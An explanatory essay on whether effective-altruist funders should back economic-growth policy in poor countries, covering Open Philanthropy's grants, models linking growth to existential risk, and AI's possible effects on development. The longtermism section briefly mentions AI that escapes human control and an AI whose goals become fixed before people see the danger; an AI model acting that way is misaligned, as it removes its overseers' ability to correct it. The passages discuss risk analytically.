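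The Asian examples are weaker evidence than they look, because Pritchett picked countries where growth followed reform. In his own paper with Hausmann and Rodrik, growth did not follow in most of the countries that reformed. The comparison with medicine has a similar problem, since doctors know from trials how many patients would have recovered without the drug, while donors don't know how many countries would have grown without the reform.

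Venezuela is a better example. Pritchett cites research suggesting that collapses are easier to predict than accelerations, and Jones and Olken found that the two look different, with collapses bringing unstable prices and falling manufacturing and investment. An adviser may therefore know a good deal about how to avoid a collapse but little about how to produce growth like China's. How useful this is to a donor depends on how many governments still make obvious mistakes. One commenter on the 2020 post cited research showing that terrible policies had become rarer than ever. Hillebrandt replied that a fifth of all countries, and a quarter of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, still had them.

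### Growth diagnostics and political bargains

Because general recipes have failed, some economists study countries one at a time. Growth diagnostics, which Hausmann and Rodrik developed with Andrés Velasco, is based on the idea that at any moment a few obstacles hold an economy back much more than the rest. The analyst might begin by asking why firms invest so little. If the reason is a shortage of finance, interest rates should be high, and firms that do get loans should expand quickly. If credit is cheap and firms still don't borrow, the problem is probably low returns, and the analyst looks for causes such as poor roads, unreliable electricity, a lack of skilled workers or the risk that officials will take the profits. Removing lesser obstacles may achieve very little, which could be one reason so many reforms disappoint.

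Hillebrandt suggested that aid agencies and bodies such as the International Growth Centre could use the method to design policies for each country. A commenter asked how well it had worked where people had tried it, which a donor would need to know. The diagnosis also depends on judgement, because an analyst who sees many obstacles has to decide which matters most.

A correct diagnosis is still of little use to a government that doesn't want to act on it. In *Development through Economic Growth* (2023), a report that Open Philanthropy commissioned, Stefan Dercon denied that ignorance is what holds poor countries back. Dercon, a former chief economist of Britain's aid department, thinks growth depends on an "elite bargain", an implicit deal among politicians, officials, soldiers, business people and others with power. Where the deal is about sharing out the state's proceeds, as he believes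 it is in Nigeria, leaders may announce reforms but won't carry them out properly.

Such bargains usually change after a crisis, as in China after Mao's death or India in 1991, and outsiders can hardly set out to cause one. Dercon therefore proposed ways to make growth more attractive to elites and the alternatives less attractive. Donors could pay for debt contracts that share the risk of bad luck, or for investigations of money that officials have stolen and moved abroad. He also proposed supporting good economic advisers inside selected countries, but to strengthen a coalition that already wants growth.

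### Founders Pledge and GiveWell

Founders Pledge took up the subject in 2020, but Clare and Goth's review called for more research. Hillebrandt and Halstead had already proposed four person-years of it. Founders Pledge's *Research database* lists two reports on growth from August 2024, but they deal with how much growth is worth and whether it improves well-being.

A GiveWell staff member replied under the 2020 post. She agreed that growth was important and said that GiveWell had already listed it as a possible area for future research. She said GiveWell would begin with health policy, including pesticide regulation, alcohol control and lead paint, because it had more experience there and the research was easier to use. She guessed that growth would be particularly hard to analyse because it results from many things at once, including infrastructure, monetary policy and peace.

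GiveWell has since moved towards raising incomes, but through programmes for people in extreme poverty rather than growth policy. *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty* (2026) describes a research team, formed in September 2025, that works on these programmes. The team has funded three pilots to test whether changes to GiveDirectly's cash transfers could make them cost-effective enough to support. It is also considering research grants on the Graduation approach. Governments now deliver about two-thirds of Graduation programmes, and GiveWell is looking into funding technical help for them, which would mean advising governments on how to run a tested programme rather than on trade or taxes. The next areas on the team's list are financial access, agriculture and humanitarian relief.

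### Open Philanthropy's first grants

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, paid for growth work. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, Latham-Proença and Kim (2024) wrote in *Economic Growth in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* that its staff were sceptical at first. Over two years, the staff reviewed the research, interviewed more than 50 experts, commissioned reports and made two trial grants.

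The first grant, in 2023, gave $500,000 for economic advice to Tamil Nadu, an Indian state of 76 million people. It allowed Arvind Subramanian, formerly the Indian government's chief economic adviser, to take leave from his university and advise the state full-time with a research team. They worked mostly on energy and public finances, which the state had identified as the main constraints on its growth. By October 2024 Tamil Nadu had adopted two of the team's proposals, separating electricity generation from distribution, and thermal power from renewables. The team had also supplied analysis for redesigning the tax on property transfers. Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in April 2024 so that Subramanian could extend the work to Punjab, which has 27 million people.

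The second grant went to ODI, a British think tank, for work in Sri Lanka, where output had fallen by 9.5 percent over 2022 and 2023 and poverty had doubled to more than a quarter of the population. ODI and a team of Sri Lankan experts published essays with 27 policy proposals, held public events and promoted their ideas in the media. The Sri Lankan economy stabilised in 2024, but O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and colleagues credited domestic policy, an IMF programme and Indian aid, and did not claim that the grant had contributed.

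Neither grant has to achieve much to be worthwhile. The Tamil Nadu grant came to less than a cent per resident. The rough discount used earlier assumes that a dollar of Indian growth does a tenth as much good as a dollar given to a very poor household. If GiveWell's top charities are ten times as good as cash, the grant would match them by raising incomes in the state by a one-time total of $50 million, or 66 cents per resident. A reform that makes electricity cheaper could easily do that. But the $50 million can include only gains caused by the grant, after allowing for the chance that Tamil Nadu would have adopted the same reforms anyway.

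Nobody can observe that contribution directly. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and colleagues admitted that they might never know whether a grantee had increased growth. They planned to track intermediate signs, such as new laws and meetings with officials, but recognised that a meeting may change nothing and a government may never implement a law. Dercon's account of elite bargains gives particular reason to worry that laws will not be implemented. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and colleagues responded with hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few large successes make up for the failures. This makes it reasonable to fund work with a low chance of success, but the funder still needs some way to recognise a success. The Tamil Nadu reforms are encouraging because the government acted on specific advice, but their effect on growth was still a prediction when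 Open Philanthropy decided to go further.

### A crowded field

Governments, development banks and aid agencies have spent many hundreds of billions of dollars trying to speed up growth. The academic economist who commented on the 2020 post doubted that a few more economists or think tanks would add much. Another commenter suspected that any easy reforms still undone were blocked for reasons that are very hard to change. Hillebrandt and Halstead replied that the field might not be crowded relative to the tens of trillions of dollars at stake. That reply doesn't help a donor much, because the size of the stakes doesn't show whether another million dollars would do any good.

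O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and colleagues described more specific advantages that a foundation has over the World Bank and other usual advisers. The average World Bank project cost about $90 million and took 19 months to approve, whereas Open Philanthropy usually gives between $50,000 and $5 million and decides in about a month, or three to six months in complicated cases. A $500,000 grant for one adviser and a small team is awkwardly small for the World Bank. Some of the usual advisers also lend to or trade with the governments they advise, so their advice may not be neutral. A foundation can fund local campaigners more easily than an aid agency can, and it can lobby rich countries.

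Their main example of lobbying was the African Growth and Opportunity Act, a 2000 American law that lets many African goods into the United States duty-free and was then due to expire in 2025. They cited an estimate by Subramanian and Justin Sandefur that it raised clothing exports from eligible countries by 1.3 percent of GDP a year from 2001 to 2005, and by 0.45 percent a year after that. A gap in this kind of lobbying is more plausible than a general shortage of economists, although an American trade law also attracts many other lobbyists.

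### Bad advice and unwilling voters

Advice that succeeds in changing policy can also do harm. Hillebrandt and Halstead argued that critics can't claim both that growth advocacy has no effect and that it is dangerous. But a critic can consistently believe that economists sometimes change policy without knowing whether the change will help, which is close to what Banerjee and Duflo think. Hillebrandt and Halstead also noted that tested programmes carry risks, citing a controversy over whether GiveDirectly's transfers had harmed recipients' neighbours. A consultant for GiveWell later re-examined data from a trial in Kenya that had found gains for the wider community, and the result held up. Growth advice can rarely be checked in this way. Open Philanthropy's precautions were to consult local experts before making a grant and to let grantees change direction when circumstances changed.

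A Brazilian effective altruist living in Chile raised a political objection. He supported market reforms but thought that most people in poor democracies did not, and pointed to Chileans who were then protesting against the policies that he believed had made their country rich. He warned that foreign effective altruists who pushed such policies would look like "greedy gringos" and their local allies like sellouts. Several of the countries that adopted growth policies successfully had been dictatorships at the time. Another commenter concluded from the same facts that founding a think tank to change a democracy's policies assumes that foreigners know what is good for voters better than the voters do, and he thought the foreigners were more likely to be wrong.

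Hillebrandt and Halstead accepted that politics counts against growth work, but noted that effective altruist funders already supported contentious causes such as criminal justice reform. The evidence on growth accelerations offers some reassurance to supporters of democracy, since moves towards democracy predicted the accelerations that lasted. Open Philanthropy replied that outsiders who try to impose policies usually fail, so it would look for debates that local people were already leading.

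Tamil Nadu fits that standard well because an Indian economist advised an elected state government, which remained free to ignore him. Sri Lanka is a harder case. An American foundation paid a British think tank to promote reforms to the Sri Lankan public. Sri Lankan experts helped write the proposals, but a voter who disliked the reforms could reasonably ask who had paid for the campaign. Lobbying in Washington for African exports largely avoids the problem because the donor is trying to change its own country's laws.

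### The Global Growth Fund

In October 2024 Open Philanthropy announced a programme of at least $30 million over three years. By May 2025 the programme had grown to at least $40 million, in partnership with another donor, the Livelihood Impact Fund. Open Philanthropy's *Introducing the New Leader of Our Economic Growth in LMICs Program* (2025) named Sandefur as the programme's head. He had spent more than 15 years at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, and had earlier advised the Tanzanian government. He called the programme's questions "almost comically big" for a philanthropy.

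The programme is now the Global Growth Fund. According to Coefficient Giving's *Global Growth*, the fund pays for policy research and advice in poorer countries and for related advocacy in rich ones. The strategies it is exploring include manufacturing for export, access to energy, relief from government debt and closer scrutiny of oil and mining revenues. The last follows Dercon's reasoning more than Pritchett's, since it aims to change what elites gain from bad policy. The results Coefficient Giving cites for the programme come from the trial grants.

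Growth remains a small part of what Coefficient Giving does for the world's poor. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving has raised its near-term commitment to GiveWell's grants to $1 billion, 25 times the minimum that the growth programme and its partner promised for three years. GiveWell also lowered its cost-effectiveness standard for 2026 grants and expects that change alone to add about $90 million in grants that year, more than twice the growth programme's three-year minimum.

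The gap doesn't show that Coefficient Giving considers growth work a worse use of each dollar. Berger has said that a policy project may well be ten times better than a health charity for an individual donor, but that his organisation has to give away a billion dollars a year or more and needs causes that can use that much. Malaria programmes can use hundreds of millions of dollars, but a state government needs only one person in Subramanian's role.

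## Growth, the long-run future and AI

Growth work and malaria charities both aim to help people who are alive today or soon will be, but many effective altruists give more weight to people who don't exist yet. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because future generations could vastly outnumber the present one. Its supporters often focus on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or another catastrophe that would damage human welfare as severely and permanently. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI that escapes human control.

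In the comments on Hillebrandt and Halstead's post, a user called cole_haus suggested that growth work had attracted so little interest because it was losing its natural supporters to existential risk, rather than to charities that distribute mosquito nets. A donor who will fund a think tank on the strength of theory and a small chance of a huge payoff no longer insists on RCTs. The same reasoning makes existential risk attractive, since the evidence there is even weaker and the stakes are larger. Berger agreed that people who accept high uncertainty for a high payoff tend to go beyond growth, to animal welfare or the far future.

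Halstead replied that these donors differ in their ethics rather than their attitude to risk, and that people work on animals or the far future because of the moral weight they give to animals and future people. The two explanations can both be true, since someone has to tolerate uncertainty to consider either cause and then has to decide how much future people count. Cole_haus had already described the likely supporter of growth work as "epistemically permissive" but "ethically conservative". There may be few such people. In a 2019 survey of effective altruists that another commenter quoted, 40 percent chose the long-term future as their main cause and 32 percent chose global poverty.

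### Cowen's case for growth

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks concern for the future is itself a reason to favour growth. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), he argued that societies should maximise sustainable growth, provided they respect human rights. His measure of wealth includes leisure and the environment as well as GDP, and "sustainable" rules out growth that endangers civilisation. Cowen thinks future people matter as much as present people, and small differences in growth compound into large differences in how wealthy they will be. By his reckoning, if American growth had been one percentage point lower from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans.

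Longtermists object that faster growth usually just brings forward a level of wealth people would have reached anyway. Suppose a reform raises growth from 2 to 3 percent for ten years. Output ends up 10 percent higher, which puts the economy about five years ahead of its old path. If humanity could otherwise survive for another million years, cutting the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 adds ten years of civilisation on average. Being five years ahead is worth less than those ten years if incomes eventually level off. Growth compares better if civilisation will probably last only a few centuries. Halstead also disagreed with Cowen, and defended growth from a person-affecting view, which gives no weight to bringing additional people into existence.

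### How growth could affect the risk of extinction

The longtermist objection treats growth and survival as separate matters. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, connected them in an economic model. The yearly risk of an existential catastrophe, δ, rises with the world's total consumption, C, and falls with its total spending on safety, H:

δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β)

Here δ̄ is a constant, and ε and β measure how strongly consumption and safety spending affect the risk. Doubling both multiplies the risk by 2^(ε−β). If ε is smaller than β, the world becomes safer as the economy grows, even if the share of resources spent on safety stays fixed. If ε is larger than β, the risk keeps rising under a fixed share, and survival depends on devoting a growing share to safety. Aschenbrenner found that an ε moderately larger than β can produce a "time of perils", in which risk first rises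 and then falls as people become rich enough to pay for safety. If ε is much larger and further research quickly becomes less productive, a catastrophe may be unavoidable.

The philosopher David Thorstad objected that the most worrying risks come from technology rather than consumption, as Harris (2023), in *Summary*, explains. The later version of the model, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, puts technology into the equation directly:

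δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which also sets the maximum possible consumption. The policy choice x is the share of that maximum that society consumes, so consumption is A times x. Society gives up the rest to lower the risk, for instance by banning a dangerous production process or paying for pandemic detection. Since α is positive, better technology raises the risk if policy stays the same. But β is larger than α, so a society can use better technology to become safer without becoming poorer. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling technology doubles the risk. Halving x then returns consumption to its old level and cuts the risk to half its original level.

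Richer societies have more reason to make this sacrifice because extra consumption is worth less to them and they would lose more in a catastrophe. Economists use a number, γ, to describe how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. When γ is 2, giving up 1 percent of consumption hurts half as much after consumption has doubled. A society that balances this loss against the value of its future will therefore at least halve the yearly risk each time its consumption doubles, even if it doesn't care about the distant future. On the logarithmic scale behind income doublings, γ is 1, so a 1 percent cut hurts equally at every income and the shift towards safety is much weaker.

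If the yearly risks of catastrophe add up to X, the chance of long-run survival is e^(−X). Suppose humanity faces a yearly risk of 0.2 percent for a century before the danger passes. The sum is 0.2, and the chance of catastrophe is about 18 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts fifty years and the chance falls to about 10 percent. Under permanent stagnation, the yearly risk stays above zero, so a catastrophe is certain in the end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that people who expect faster growth have a more valuable future to protect, and so more reason to be careful now.

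Faster growth does not always help. If safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, faster technological progress can outpace them, and in one of the paper's examples this reduces the chance of survival to zero. If the danger lies in inventing a technology rather than in living with it, and each invention carries a fixed risk, inventing faster does not change the total risk, and stopping would lower it. Faster growth can also raise the risk if policy is bad, or if growth speeds up dangerous technologies more than protective ones. In a revision with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude more cautiously that some positive rate of technological growth minimises the total risk, that this rate "may easily be high", and that faster growth above it endangers survival.

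Critics doubt that governments behave like the model's planner. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a Forum discussion of the 2019 draft, one commenter argued that countries may spend on dangerous technology for fear that a rival will conquer them, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that people may never take the safety measures the model predicts if an AI system's goals become fixed before they recognise the danger. In the main model of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), growth doesn't make safety relatively more valuable, because each unit of AI services keeps the same value however many people already have.

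Another reader, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, thought the argument probably fails if AI makes peak risk high enough. The same reader noted that people worried about existential risk mostly try to raise spending on safety without changing growth. This is a serious difficulty for a longtermist case for growth work, because the model gives good reason to doubt that stagnation is safe but doesn't compare a dollar spent on growth with a dollar spent directly on safety.

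### Catch-up and frontier growth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model faster technological progress for the whole world. A donor who helps Burundi grow is supporting catch-up growth, which comes from adopting existing technology and methods, whereas frontier growth comes from new technology, mostly in rich countries. Hillebrandt argued under the 2020 post that growth in Burundi would add little to world growth, was unlikely to bring forward the risks of AI or biotechnology any time soon, and might even make the world more stable. If it did add a little risk, he thought donors could fund both growth and separate work to offset that risk.

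Halstead answered a commenter's list of fears about growth. He found it hard to see how growth in most poor countries would affect AI, though he made an exception for China. He thought better health systems would probably reduce pandemic risk. Growth would worsen climate change, he said, but would also help poor countries afford flood defences and more efficient farming. He conceded that growth makes countries more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, but thought it very unlikely that today's poor countries would build thousands of warheads.

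Another user, Michael Wiebe, expected catch-up growth to have good effects on both climate change and AI risk. The commenter who had listed the fears was unconvinced, since fast-growing poor countries had historically polluted heavily, and a larger number of developed countries could make it harder to agree on limits to dangerous technology. Someone else asked whether donors could promote growth in poor countries without also promoting it in rich ones. They probably can with a project like the electricity reforms in Tamil Nadu. This is less clear for a success on the scale of China's, since catch-up growth can turn a country into a leading producer of new technology. Poor countries' distance from the technological frontier also limits the longtermist benefits of their growth. If catch-up growth hardly speeds up dangerous technology, it hardly speeds up protective technology either, and the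 countries that develop the most advanced AI are already rich.

Open Philanthropy supports frontier growth as well. In March 2025 it announced the Abundance and Growth Fund, which was to spend at least $120 million over three years on speeding up scientific and economic progress and lowering the cost of living, mainly in rich countries. The fund works on problems such as restrictive housing rules and slow scientific institutions. The arguments about existential risk apply most directly to this kind of growth. Matt Clancy, the economist who leads the fund, had examined them in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). He thought people should take seriously the claim that safety deserves more consideration than faster growth, all else being equal. He also set out Aschenbrenner's reply that a society that gets rich sooner may spend fewer years in danger.

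### The argument for explosive growth

AI could raise growth by far more than the one or two percentage points under debate. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson examined whether AI could drive explosive growth, which he defined as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year. At that rate, output doubles in less than three years.

A standard equation for research, which Aschenbrenner also uses, shows how this could happen. The number of new ideas each year is S^λ × A^φ, where S is the number of scientists and A is the stock of existing ideas. Because φ is below 1, new ideas become harder to find relative to the existing stock, and lasting growth requires more and more scientists. The long-run growth rate therefore depends on population growth. If AI can do the scientists' work, society can add researchers by building computers. More ideas raise output, more output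 pays for more computers, and the computers produce more ideas. If the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A and λ + φ is greater than 1, the growth rate keeps rising.

Official growth figures have so far been ordinary. In October 2025 the IMF expected the world economy to grow by 3.2 percent that year and 3.1 percent in 2026, a pace that doubles output in about 22 years. These figures are weak evidence about the future, because the loop works fully only once AI can do most of the tasks in research and production. Until then, the slowest tasks hold back the rest. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a 2026 call for projects on global health and wellbeing, gives medicine as an example. AI may greatly speed up reading the literature and designing molecules while laboratory work, clinical trials and factory construction remain slow. The call nevertheless treats explosive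 growth as one of several possibilities that funders should prepare for.

### What AI could mean for poor countries

Explosive growth at the frontier would not automatically reach a farmer in Malawi. In *We don't know why Malawi is poor*, Mousa (2026), who works at Coefficient Giving, responds to the claim that AI would set off growth in poor countries by raising farm yields. She answers that earlier advances in farming did not have that effect in many countries. In 1994, just after the genocide, Rwanda's GDP per capita was $575 and Malawi's was $976. Thirty years later, Mousa reports, Rwanda's was $3,265 and Malawi's was $1,634, although Malawi had been at peace throughout and had held regular elections. Low yields, few factories and little electricity mostly describe Malawi's poverty rather than explain it. She argues that anyone forecasting AI-driven growth has to specify how AI would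 overcome whatever kept the earlier advances from producing growth.

One reader explained Malawi's poverty by pointing to an index of economic freedom that ranked the country 147th out of 165. Another replied that inflation, which lowers Malawi's score, is often a symptom of poverty, and added that demand for maize is limited, so better yields would not make smallholders much richer. A third complained that the essay mentions AI only in its last paragraph and hardly considers what it might make possible. The criticism is fair, because ignorance about Malawi justifies wide uncertainty rather than pessimism. That ignorance is also a problem for growth work, because if economists don't know why Malawi is poor, a donor can't be confident that the advisers it pays will recommend the right reforms.

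Poor countries also have less of the work that AI currently does best. According to *AI won't be the next leapfrog miracle*, another of Mousa's essays, about 57 percent of workers in low-income countries are in agriculture and a third are in services, compared with 3 percent and roughly 74 percent in high-income countries. She notes that 600 million Africans still lack electricity, 140 years after the technology became useful.

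A greater danger is that AI will close the route other countries took out of poverty. *AI and the future of development* describes how low labour costs, together with industrial policy, helped Bangladesh to dominate textiles and Vietnam to become a centre for electronics. If machines make cheap labour unimportant, factories may return to rich countries. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* adds that rich countries would lose their main economic reason to admit immigrants. This would weaken both of Pritchett's preferred remedies for poverty, growth and migration. The Center for Global Development points out that factories already rely more on machinery and technology, which reduces the number of workers they can employ.

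AI's effect on inequality between countries depends on which workers it replaces. *What will AI do to global inequality* uses the Heckscher-Ohlin model, in which countries export goods that make heavy use of whatever they have in abundance. Poor countries have plenty of workers, so they export clothing and other goods that take a lot of labour. Cheap robots would erode that advantage. But if AI takes over office work long before robots can sew or build, manual labour becomes relatively scarce and its price may rise. One reader of Mousa's Malawi essay expected this and advised poor countries to prepare to export a lot. Even then, countries that export office work, such as software or call-centre services, could lose income. The World Bank's 2026 *World Development Report* calls AI a "lifeline" for developing countries, while the UN Development Programme warns of rising inequality between countries.

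Coefficient Giving's call for proposals responds to several of these possibilities. Mousa (2026) announced it on the EA Forum in June 2026, in *Coefficient Giving RFP*. It offers $10–30 million in total, less than the Global Growth Fund's budget, and leaves catastrophic risks to another of the funder's programmes. One suggested project would design growth strategies for countries that can no longer rely on export manufacturing, one of the routes the Global Growth Fund is exploring. Others would study how governments can raise taxes when wages shrink, or track jobs in outsourcing every quarter. According to the call, explosive growth may make it technically possible to end poverty, but it remains uncertain how the gains would be distributed. There is little precedent for large, sustained transfers from rich countries to poor ones, according to The Argument.

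Coefficient Giving also wants research on how estimates of cost-effectiveness should change, including the weight given to health relative to income. Much depends on timing, because a growth acceleration typically brings its benefits over ten to thirty years. If AI made poor countries rich within twenty years, a reform that began to work in ten would have only a decade to make a difference, while a child saved by a mosquito net would live to enjoy the new wealth. If AI instead made export-led growth impossible in twenty years, helping a country industrialise before then could be worth much more than past accelerations suggest.
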